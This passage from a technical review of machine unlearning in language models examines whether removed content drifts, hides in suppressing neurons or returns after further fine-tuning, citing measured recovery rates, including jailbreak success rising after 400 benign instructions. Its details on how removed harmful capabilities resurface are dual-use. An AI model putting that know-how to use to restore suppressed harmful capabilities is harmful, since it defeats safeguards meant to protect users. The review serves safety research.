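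Any distance measured across an unlearning run can also register movement where none occurred. If a removal finds exactly the right connections and disables them in place, their causal effects fall to zero, and Circuit Distance counts the whole drop as movement. Most of the other runs trained the model to perform the target task, which is the opposite of removal. Chen and colleagues also stopped measuring when the removal ended, at time 1 in the timeline used earlier, so their results do not cover later fine-tuning of the unlearned model.

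### Finding the circuit after training

If the problem is that the location is out of date, a location from the finished model should work better. Chen and colleagues tested this with what they call "future" localization. They trained a model with all weights free, extracted its circuit at the end, and then used that circuit to decide which components to train. Accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA was higher than with the circuit found at the start.

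This is stronger evidence than the comparison with random components, because the two runs differ only in when the circuit was located. But it covers only one skill. Using the finished model's circuit to guide training is also impractical as it stands, because the circuit can't be located until training is done.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit without the full run. They fine-tune the model briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate and record the change in the weights, Δθ. They then extrapolate in that direction:

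later score ≈ score now + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

S is the gradient of a component's importance score with respect to the weights, or how fast the score changes as training changes the weights. K sets how far to extrapolate. The right distance isn't known in advance, so they average over ten random values of K. The added term plays the same role as the second-derivative term that SalUn's mask leaves out. A trial run on 1% of the data gave better predictions than one on 10%, which they attribute to the need for Δθ to stay small.

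Chen, Zhu and Wang report that fine-tuning Mistral-7B works better with their method than with existing localization methods, and that the method scales to models with 13 and 30 billion weights. The method aims to find the components that will perform a task once the model has learned it. Unlearning has no such circuit to find, because a model that has truly lost the content has no circuit for it. A removal method could perhaps predict where the content would go if it survived, but they do not test that.

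### How much of the movement is noise

Two extractions from the same weights can give different circuits. Chen and colleagues do not report the Circuit Distance between two such extractions, so there is no baseline to subtract from a value like 1.65.

In the run on Induction alone, with all weights free, the distance rose from 0 to 1.25 in the first epoch and then stayed between 1.25 and 1.65 for the other nine. Noise would produce this pattern, whereas gradual migration would normally make the distance keep growing. The first value is zero only because it compares a circuit with itself. Circuit Stability also fell from 0.63 to 0.23 over the first epoch, so at that point two samples of the data gave barely related rankings.

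Other results suggest that some of the measured distance reflects real change rather than noise, though how much is unknown. By the tenth epoch, stability had risen to 0.89, higher than at the start, and the distance was still 1.35. On another task, Chen and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set from 500 to 100,000 examples, and the attention distance fell only from 1.57 to 1.50. If the extraction also used the larger sets, sampling error should have shrunk about fourteenfold, and a distance made up mostly of that error would have fallen much further.

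Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the noise directly by redrawing the prompts 100 times and rerunning circuit discovery each time on unchanged models. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. It averaged 0.56 over three small models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Circuits in Llama-3.2-1B were less stable than those in the older and smaller GPT-2 Small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8.

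Circuits can also vary with the wording of the prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 Small for each sentence in a subject-verb agreement task. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. Méloux and colleagues found much more agreement between paraphrases, with an index of 0.80, but they averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase this task. If a model already has several routes to an answer, a study that uses only one template may report that the circuit moved when training has only changed which route the template triggers.

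Noise can make one circuit look like two, so that it appears to have moved, but it seldom makes two unrelated circuits look alike. A finding that a circuit stayed in place is therefore more reliable than a finding that it moved.

### Stronger, weaker or somewhere else

Circuit Distance also combines changes in the strength of connections with changes in their ranking, which matter differently for unlearning. Suppose three connections have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If training doubles all of them, the distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the ranking stays the same. If training instead lowers the first to 0.1 and raises the third to 0.5, the distance is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, but the third connection is now the most important. A mask that targeted the most important connection before this training would still cover it in the first case but not in the second.

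Instruction tuning seems to produce mostly the first kind of change. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when the prompt contradicts something they know, for example by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They compared base models of three to four billion weights, from three families, with their instruction-tuned versions. The base models followed the false statement 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned models 22% to 37%.

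The attention heads that push a model's answer towards the prompt or towards memory stayed nearly the same after tuning. Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads in each group, and seven to nine of the top ten were the same before and after. Two random selections of ten would almost never share more than one. The median layer of the important heads shifted by at most two layers. When they suppressed the top five prompt-following heads, the rate of following the false statement fell by 31 to 83 points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones, which started from a lower rate. Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

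The connections between components overlapped less, with a Jaccard index of 0.39 to 0.61 for the top fifty. That is close to the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found with no training, so it is weak evidence of rewiring. The index also depends on the cut-off, at 0.67 in all three families for the top ten connections and between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top thousand. The prompts came from a single dataset, and in two of the families 70% of them were about athletes and their sports.

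Gupta, Zhang and Jin reached a similar conclusion about a different behaviour in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026). They studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In three tuned models, restoring eight attention heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the tuned model barely changed the behaviour, so the change made by tuning was not mainly in those weights.

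The hints became more effective between two late stages of training, and Gupta and colleagues traced much of this change to earlier parts of the network. Exchanging the two models' attention patterns in six layers below the important heads moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. The heads were therefore still a good place to intervene, even though training had altered earlier layers and so changed how the model used the heads.

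They also trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no hints. In chat format, the model then followed hints about as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Eight heads they had found in a different tuned model accounted for 54% to 73% of the switches. The base model already followed hints in plain text, so the training made existing components active in a new setting rather than creating the behaviour. If unwanted content can behave in the same way, a small amount of benign, unrelated training could bring it back without moving it to different components.

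### Connections that changed within one epoch

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, found much faster turnover when they continued pretraining models on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia articles. After each of ten epochs, they extracted instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B's circuit for naming a country's head of state, keeping the 50,000 connections with the largest effects. Most of the original connections had dropped out after the first epoch, and the overlap with the original circuit continued to fall.

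The weights changed very little. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, and they applied it only to the query and value matrices in the attention blocks. The MLP weights did not change, so any facts stored in them were still there, and the turnover must reflect changes in how the model retrieved or used those facts.

Mousavi and colleagues also tested the original circuit inside later versions of the model, counting how often the correct word was among its top ten predictions. The circuit did best in the last epochs, well after most of its connections had fallen out of the top 50,000. They take the ups and downs of these scores as a sign that the model never consolidated the new facts. But a circuit that still produces the answers has not lost the content. It may have become one of several routes to the answers, or many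 of its connections may have fallen just below the cut-off.

The measurement also used only one sentence template and 16 countries. Five repeated extractions gave practically identical scores, so the procedure is repeatable, but other countries or another wording might give a different circuit.

Someone who located the circuit before the training and deleted it afterwards would probably remove a working route to the facts, but would miss many of the connections that had since become more important. This problem for unlearning is different from the one that arises when content moves.

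### Directions that changed while the activations looked alike

Comparing activations directly is another way to look for drift. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The tool-calling run used 50 examples, and the others used 2,000 each. Chopra measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction, on held-out examples at layers 7, 13 and 22 of the model's 26.

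The raw activations seemed to change very little, with similarity never falling below 0.96. Chopra then passed the same activations through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model and kept fixed. At layer 22, the similarity of the feature strengths dropped to 0.56 after training on logical inference and to 0.71 after training on mathematics or on refusals. Earlier layers changed less, with a similarity of 0.87 at layer 7 after logical inference training.

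A cosine of 0.96 is compatible with the drop in feature similarity. It corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, which leaves a perpendicular component 28% as long as the vector. The autoencoders also set every feature below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch a feature off completely. Chopra did not test how much a random change of the same size would lower the feature similarity, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

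Chopra also concludes that refusal training disturbs early layers more than the other tasks do, which would matter for removing harmful behaviour. The evidence is 30 altered features at layer 7, compared with 10 at layer 22. However, the procedure takes ten features from every direction of change it flags as unusual, so the comparison is between three flagged directions and one.

The experiment shows that similar raw activations are weak evidence that the directions found by an autoencoder have kept their old strengths. A removal that targets one of these directions depends on that direction keeping its strength. The experiment does not follow any particular piece of content.

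### The size of the component matters

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from tracking components of different sizes. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 most important neurons for a task in a base model and in its instruction-tuned version. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two versions shared 17 neurons for refusing requests, 29 for naming capitals and 39 for matching verbs to subjects. In Qwen2.5-3B, the counts were 28, 58 and 24. Yet in both versions the neurons were concentrated in the same late layers. Even 17 is well above chance, since two random sets of 200 from the last three layers of Llama-3.2-1B would share only one or two. But a removal aimed at the base model's 200 neurons would miss most of the tuned version's 200.

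In Qwen, capitals (facts) kept more of their neurons than verb agreement (a skill), but in Llama they kept fewer. These counts therefore do not fit a simple division in which neurons for facts stay put while those for skills move.

| Study | What it compares | Training in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandere and colleagues | Top ten attention heads | Instruction tuning | Seven to nine shared |
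| *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* | Top 5% of connections | Instruction tuning | Many shared, in a different order |
| *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* | Top 200 neurons | Instruction tuning | 8% to 29% shared |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Top 50,000 connections | Continued pretraining with LoRA | Most replaced in one epoch |
| Chopra | Autoencoder features at layer 22 | Fine-tuning on one task | Similarity of 0.56 to 0.87 |

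*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull a model's estimate towards it. The circuits in the base and tuned versions had slightly fewer top connections in common than the circuits for high and low anchors within a single model. Tuning therefore changed the circuit only a little more than switching between high and low anchors did.

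Attention heads can be replaced too, given enough training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows verb agreement through the pretraining of Pythia-1B, a small open model. Early on, a head in layer 15 carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Later, a head in layer 13 took over, and the neurons that had worked with the first head switched to the second. The function fully relocated, but this happened while the model was still learning language from scratch, which changes a model far more than a typical fine-tuning run does.

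The training data also differ. Chen and colleagues trained on the same task whose circuit they tracked, so training acted directly on that circuit's components. Instruction tuning covers many tasks and may change any one circuit very little. A customer's later fine-tuning is probably more like instruction tuning, unless its data overlap with the removed content.

For targeted unlearning, a list of layers or heads is likely to stay accurate longer than a list of neurons, though none of these studies tracked the individual weights that SalUn and WAGLE select. Larger units last longer partly because they are less precise. When Chen and colleagues varied the size of the located circuit, they got their best results with 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total. A mask that large will still cover most of what matters after further training, but it gives up most of the precision that localizing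 was meant to provide.

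## Where does a removed concept go when the model is retrained?

Drift moves content between components that all still work. After a removal, some components no longer work as they did before, and further training acts on what remains. That training can rebuild the content in other components or restore content that the removal had only suppressed.

### A model with two units

Suppose a model answers one question by adding the outputs of two units. Unit A contributes 0.9 and unit B contributes 0.1, which gives the correct total of 1.0. A rule like that of Dai and colleagues, which keeps only components scoring above a fifth of the highest score, would select A and ignore B. Deleting A then leaves an output of 0.1.

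Suppose that later training includes the same question and that A stays at zero. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for B is B − 1, so a step size of 0.5 closes half of the remaining gap each time:

B = 0.1 → 0.55 → 0.775 → 0.8875.

Three retraining steps restore 89% of the correct output, all from unit B, which the localization had left out. The localization was accurate, because B contributed very little at the time.

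Later training can raise B without including the original question. Suppose a related question drives B half as strongly, so that its output is 0.5B, and its correct answer is 0.5. Setting B to 1 fits this question too. Each step now closes an eighth of the gap between B and 1. After three steps B has reached about 0.40, and the output for the original question has quadrupled.

If A can also train, both units get the same gradient, and a single step on the original question adds 0.45 to each. A becomes 0.45 and B becomes 0.55, so the output is now correct, and nearly half of it comes from A, the deleted unit.

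A removal might also leave units A and B unchanged and add a third, C, which contributes −1.0. The output is zero, as intended, but A still contributes 0.9. If later training on something else weakens C to −0.4, the output rises to 0.6 without the model learning anything about the question. This is unmasking rather than rebuilding, in which B grows.

### Pruning half of a small model

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Barez and Cohen (2024) studied how a model rebuilds concepts after they are removed. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a six-layer language model, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then scored each neuron for concept saliency, which measures how strongly the neuron activates on words belonging to a concept, such as place names. They pruned the half of all neurons with the highest saliency by setting their weights to zero,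 and retrained the model on the same task.

The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining, it had risen to 0.915.

Lo and colleagues scored the neurons again to see where the concept had gone. The last layer's share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. The concept had spread to earlier layers more than it had left the later ones, since the neurons with the highest saliency were still near the end of the network. In GPT-2, a larger model with twelve layers, the concept spread almost evenly across the layers, and the last layer's share rose from 1% to 11%.

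Lo and colleagues also measured concept similarity, which compares what a neuron responds to after retraining with what it responded to in the original model. In DistilBERT, the neurons that came to represent the pruned concept tended to score high on both measures, so they seem to have represented something related in the original model. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" had returned alongside the place words. Lo and colleagues call such neurons primed for relearning, but they warn that the correlation does not establish a definite link. Primed neurons would correspond to unit B, which grows fastest when the training data already activate it.

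This is good evidence that a network can recover from losing half its neurons, but weaker evidence about targeted removal, because the pruning damaged much more than the target concept. Place names made up about 30% of the names in the data, so a model that had lost only place names could still have found up to about 70% of all names. In one run that Lo and colleagues report in detail, the pruned model found 13%. In DistilGPT2, another small model, pruning random neurons did even more damage than pruning the salient ones. The collapse in the score is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons held the concept.

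The random control doesn't establish where the concept went, either. In DistilGPT2 before any pruning, Lo and colleagues located 26% of the concept's neurons in the last layer in the targeted experiment and 7% in the random one. Because these starting points differ so much, it is hard to compare how the concept moved in the two experiments.

The speed of recovery is also less striking than it looks, because the model may simply have been learning the task again. The retraining data were full of labelled place names, and the model recovered in two epochs after taking only three to learn the task originally. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as part of its evidence that models recover forgotten knowledge even from unrelated data, but Lo and colleagues did not test unrelated data.

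### Holding the deleted units at zero

If pruned neurons can train again, some of the concept may return to the neurons that held it before, as happened when A was free to change. Lo and colleagues say the concept moves to the remaining neurons, but their pseudocode sets the pruned weights to zero once and then retrains, with no step to keep them at zero. It also computes similarity for relearned neurons that belong to the pruned set. A high similarity could then mean that a pruned place-name neuron was representing place names again.

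Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, studied an image classifier trained to recognise both faces and objects. For each task, they identified the 20% of units in the last convolutional layer (the last layer of image filters) that mattered most. Switching off the face units lowered accuracy on faces from 92.5% to 30.5%. They then retrained the network, either switching the units off only at the start or keeping them off throughout.

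Face recognition returned to its old level or better in both cases. It recovered even when the face units and the object units both stayed off permanently, so a network can rebuild a removed concept in other units.

When the units were free to recover, though, the network used them again. Miao and Dobs tested this by switching off the original units again after retraining. Switching off the object units did about as much harm as it had in the original network. The network reused the face units more after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone. If later training can overwrite a deletion, the concept may therefore return partly in the original units and partly in others, in proportions that depend on the training.

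Miao and Dobs did not identify which units took over face recognition. They also left all the earlier layers intact, so the features that distinguish one face from another may have survived there. If so, the remaining units in the last layer only had to learn to use those features, which is much easier than learning to recognize faces from scratch.

### Neurons that hide an answer

Unlike deletion, fine-tuning can teach a model to block a fact instead of losing it, because a loss that penalises the right answer falls in either case as that answer becomes unlikely. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that common methods mostly block facts, through what they call spurious unlearning neurons, which work like unit C.

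They measure a neuron's influence on an answer as

A = h × ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the right answer. A positive value means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means it works against it. If unlearning erased the fact, the positive influences should shrink. If unlearning hid the fact, the negative ones should grow. Yang and colleagues compared the two changes across the attention and MLP blocks of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with three billion weights. For most methods, the growth in negative influence was much larger than the loss of positive influence. The new suppression was concentrated in the query and key matrices of the attention blocks, which control the words each position draws information from.

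Part of this result may come from the measure itself. In the simplest case, a neuron affects P only through the right answer's score z, and ∂P/∂z = P(1 − P). If unlearning lowers P from 0.9 to 0.3, this factor rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Every influence, positive or negative, would then become 2.3 times as large, even if each neuron's effect on the score had stayed the same. Yang and colleagues count only growth in negative influence, so their totals could indicate new suppressors when none had formed. They report that positive influences also grew under gradient difference, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

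Their second measurement avoids the problem. They took the activations at each layer, converted them directly into word probabilities, and checked whether the right answer beat a randomly chosen wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, the right answer won only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. A model that had lost the fact should be near chance, which is 50%, so a score this far below it is a sign that the fact is still there.

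Yang and colleagues then retrained the unlearned models. The forget set was 5% of FaithUn, a benchmark of 664 questions about 200 celebrities. In the harmful test, they fine-tuned each model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and measured its accuracy on the rest. In the benign test, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. They tried several learning rates and reported the highest accuracy during retraining, averaged over three runs.

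| Removal method | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| DPO (preferring a refusal to the answer) | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| KLUE (training only located MLP neurons) | 57.1% | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Every method started at 0% accuracy, but only because Yang and colleagues left out the questions that the unlearned model still got right. They stopped each removal when accuracy fell to 33%, the level of guessing among three options, and treated the remaining correct answers as luck. A model that made new guesses on the questions they kept would also get about 33% right. None of the benign results in the table exceeds that, so they are not evidence that the facts came back in this model.

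The harmful results are stronger. Accuracy rose well above 33% for gradient ascent, RMU and KLUE after training on only two or three questions, a tenth of the forget set. The test set was also small, so each question was worth roughly four or five percentage points. NPO stayed below chance throughout, which could mean that it had removed the facts or that its suppression survived the retraining.

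In Qwen 2.5, another model with three billion weights, two results after benign training do exceed chance. After the Alpaca training, accuracy was 36.4% for the model unlearned with DPO, only slightly above guessing, and 63.6% for the one unlearned with gradient ascent. But gradient ascent had also cut accuracy on other celebrity questions from 74.8% to 36.2%, so the model had nearly lost the ability to answer this kind of question. The Alpaca training may have repaired that general ability and brought the forgotten facts back with it.

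The harmful retraining also changed the neurons' influences, whose correlation before and after retraining was 0.73 under gradient ascent and 0.87 under NPO. Yang and colleagues conclude that retraining disrupts the suppressing neurons. The order of the two methods fits their account, but two methods are too few to establish it. Recovery also fell when they penalised new negative influence during the removal, which is better evidence for their account.

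### What survives in the weights

Earlier evidence for hiding comes from Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to unlearn ten well-known subjects each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. The training used gradient difference or DPO on 6,000 passages per subject, taken from the models' pretraining data or a replica of it. Then they put pieces of the original model back into the unlearned one, five layers at a time, to find which piece restored the answers.

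In the MLP layers, they restored the value vectors separately from the coefficients, which are how strongly each neuron fires. Their knowledge recovery score is

1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring),

where the error is the squared difference between the outputs of the altered model and the original one. A score of 1 means complete recovery.

| Restored from the original model | Recovery score |
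|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, later layers | Above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, so the model's failure to answer did not come from changes to them. Restoring the coefficients worked even with the value vectors left as they were after unlearning, so those vectors could still produce the right words. Part of the recovery from restoring attention came from later MLP layers responding to the restored signal. When Hong and colleagues blocked this response, restoring attention alone recovered only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the coefficients still recovered 0.8.

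They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge unchanged and alters how the model retrieves it. The evidence supports this for the value vectors, but it doesn't show that the whole fact survived. The restored coefficients came from the original model, which could produce the answer, so they already specified which neurons should fire. A value vector in one of the last layers may do little more than make a certain word more likely. If so, the answer came from the restored coefficients, and the unlearned model only turned it into words.

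*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) describes a test that patches in the opposite direction, copying activations from the unlearned model into the original one, which avoids importing the answer. If the original model still produces the answer, either the copied activations contain it or the rest of the model can still supply it. The test therefore also copies activations from a model trained without the forget set, as a baseline. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations disrupt the answer as much as the baseline's do, and 0 means that they don't disrupt it at all.

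*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to test whether features can be restored after unlearning, and reports that most approximate methods leave the targeted content recoverable in the intermediate layers.

### Telling rebuilding from unmasking

The clearest test is to undo the suspected suppression at time 1, before any later training, and see whether the content returns. If it does, the model had it all along, because no training has taken place that could have rebuilt it. This inference holds only if the patch that undoes the suppression doesn't supply the content itself, as coefficients restored from the original model might.

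After the content has returned, a researcher can test where it is now held by switching off the components that held it at time 0. If the content disappears again, it came back in those same components; otherwise, other components now supply it. Miao and Dobs used this test on the face and object units.

| Test | Rebuilt elsewhere | Unmasked in place |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the suppression at time 1, without training | Content stays absent | Content returns |
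| Switch off the original components at time 2 | Content stays | Content disappears |
| Ask about unrelated removed facts that the later training left out | Still missing | May return with the others |

In the third test, designed by Deeb and Roger, training on some removed facts restored others that could not be inferred from them. Rebuilding cannot explain this, so for the methods they tried on pretrained facts, most of the recovery must have been unmasking. The facts could still have survived in components other than those a localization method would pick.

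Redundant components complicate the second test. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that copy the right name into a sentence if the heads that usually do so are disabled. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned the model on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which should end with "Rebecca". After three epochs, one backup head had become a main one, and its direct contribution to the right name had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. If a removal disabled the main heads, a backup could maintain the behaviour without learning anything new. Switching off the original heads would then leave the behaviour intact, which would look like rebuilding. To rule this out, the researcher also has to test the backups at time 1.

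Chhabra and colleagues also saw a mechanism return to its original location. They fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended with the wrong name, which stopped the main attention heads from copying the right one. Retraining on correct sentences for a few epochs restored the original mechanism in the same heads. Even after three epochs of training on random names, the model still ranked the right name slightly above the others, so retraining could strengthen this remaining preference.

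How fast a model relearns a concept is another clue to whether a trace of it remains. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned German, then switched to another language and lost their German through ordinary forgetting, not deliberate removal. When retrained on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers cut out the earliest layers, which suggests that the trace was in those layers.

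A model's weights can also retain a trace of a capability that its outputs don't show. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes two models trained to give the same outputs as a third that lacked a capability. One started from weights that held the capability and the other from random weights. Both matched the third model almost perfectly, but when they were fine-tuned on the capability, the first regained it quickly and the second learned it slowly.

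Relearning without such a comparison doesn't separate the two mechanisms. Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores the original score. For a single removal request, they fine-tune on the forget set itself, which teaches the removed content directly, so even a model that had truly lost that content might recover its score.

### Later training can also weaken what is hidden

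Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied unmasking in a network small enough to trace completely, which compresses sixteen inputs into four numbers and reconstructs all sixteen. They trained it to stop reporting one input, B, and measured how well its output still distinguished cases where B was present from cases where it was absent. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the compression step fixed, suppression lowered the score to 0.505. Restoring only the constant added to B's output raised it to 0.815 with no training.

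A larger output does not by itself show recovery. Another edit, which removed the minus sign from B's hidden score, made the output much larger but lowered detection to 0.159, because the network now responded more when B was absent. A test of re-emergence in a language model also needs to check whether the answers depend on the question, since a model that starts naming a dangerous chemical in reply to every question has not recovered the knowledge.

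When the compression step was also trained, restoring the constant no longer helped, and detection stayed at 0.501. Samanta and colleagues traced this to the other fifteen outputs. Training on the loss from those outputs alone shrank B's contribution to the four numbers from 0.2 to 0.0025. Training reduced B's contribution because it interfered with the other reconstructions. When they set B to zero in every training example, its contribution did not shrink.

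Even then, a more flexible probe detected B with a score of 0.718, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. With a little noise added to the four numbers, the probe did no better than guessing. Further training had made the hidden content weaker and easier to disrupt but had not completely removed it. It is unknown whether language models behave this way, but in this network the effect of later training depended on whether the suppressed input still appeared in the data.

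## How much removed content returns under ordinary further training?

Further training on data that doesn't contain the removed content can bring back anything from almost none to almost all of it. The amount depends on the removal method, length of training and form of the new data. Most of the removals described here could change weights throughout the model. The main exceptions are SalUn, SHS, SSD and UCE, which change only selected weights. Researchers tested all four on images.

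### Text with the same form as the removed text

Yoon and colleagues, who found that on-topic data had less of an advantage than the BLUR benchmark suggested, think the form of the data matters more. They define the syntactic similarity of two strings as

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where |s| is the length of a string and d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. For example, "born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" have 12 characters each and differ by four substitutions, so their similarity is 0.67. The similarity of two datasets is the average over all pairs of sentences. Because the measure counts characters, it picks up shared words as well as shared grammar, but two measures based on grammar alone gave the same ordering of the datasets.

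In their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues took a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model that had learned all of TOFU and made it unlearn ten of the 200 fictional authors. The test was to give those authors' full names from details such as a birthplace and a date of birth. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two datasets. The topical set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and its similarity to the test questions was 0.23. The syntactic set contained questions about the full names of different authors, and its similarity was 0.45.

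In one comparison, further training on the topical set brought back none of the names in 47 steps, while training on the syntactic set brought back 20% after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. Each name counts for about ten points, so the final drop is about one name and means little. The syntactic set also restored more names than the topical set after all three removal methods, which were gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB, which trains the model to diverge from its original self on the forget set, suppressed the names earliest, and training on the syntactic set then restored all of them. A model that had never seen the ten authors stayed at 0% with either dataset, so the new data did not supply the names.

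The topical set was at a disadvantage because its answers train the model to go from an author's name to a birthplace, as in "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City", while the test requires the opposite. Language models often cannot reverse a fact they have learned. Other on-topic questions might help even though these did not.

Yoon and colleagues explain the effect of form by looking at the answers word by word. Most answers begin with a shared opening, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. The removal raised the loss on this opening more than on the names. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Most of the names had therefore survived, and the removal had mainly stopped the model from producing the opening. Training on other authors' names restores the opening.

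To test this, they had GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions so that they no longer shared a form, which cut their similarity to the syntactic set from 0.45 to 0.22, and then repeated the removal. After 50 steps of removal, fine-tuning no longer brought the names back, and supplying the opening no longer helped. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the other authors, scoring 0.31 on average instead of 0.16. This is good evidence for the explanation because only the wording of the questions changed. But the model had learned these names by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove such facts much more thoroughly than facts learned in pretraining.

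Two tests on pretrained knowledge gave similar results with weaker controls. In the first, Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter, then trained it on trivia about other fictional worlds. GPT-4o's ratings of its Harry Potter answers returned to the original level and sometimes exceeded it. Training on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though they contained the answers to five of the ten test questions. Ratings above the original level suggest that the trivia also taught the model how to answer trivia questions. Training the original model on the same trivia would show how much this contributed to the gain.

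The second test removed biology texts from Zephyr-7B, including a passage about two enzymes. Yoon and colleagues then trained the model on a version of that passage in which nonsense replaced the key words, so that a family of enzymes became a family of "stalactites". Within about 24 training steps, the model answered five questions about the original passage nearly as well as before the removal. But the nonsense version still named the enzyme ACE, so it shared some of the original's topic as well as its form.

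In BLUR's Harry Potter test, further training on placeholder Latin ("Lorem ipsum") restored about as much of the model's old wording as training on passages about Harry Potter did. The Latin cannot have taught the model anything about the books, so the removal may have disrupted the model's output in some general way that any further training partly repaired.

### Four hundred ordinary instructions

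Most removal methods start from a list of what to forget. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify only what to keep, such as medical knowledge, and try to make the model forget everything else. The model generates varied text, and training then pushes its word probabilities on that text towards a uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely. The full loss is

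loss = λ × average of log p(x) + (1 − λ) × retain loss,

where x is text from the model itself, p is the probability the model gives it, and λ sets the balance. This changes the whole model. A separate check looks at each output distribution and returns a fixed refusal if it is close enough to uniform.

Sasaki and colleagues tested four models with one to seven billion weights. When they kept only the models' medical knowledge, the models gave harmful replies to at most 1% of test prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). Fine-tuning on 400 Alpaca examples then raised this attack success rate to about 40%. The original models' rates were 0% to 9% on plain harmful questions and 10% to 53% on jailbreaks, so 40% would be within the original range for jailbreaks but far above it for plain questions.

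Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. The ability to give harmful replies probably survived, because 400 general instructions are unlikely to have taught it. But the 40% doesn't measure how much of the unlearning the fine-tuning reversed, since fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training of a model that never underwent unlearning. In the Llama model with three billion weights, ordinary medical fine-tuning raised the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18% to 60%. A fair baseline would be the original model fine-tuned on the same 400 examples.

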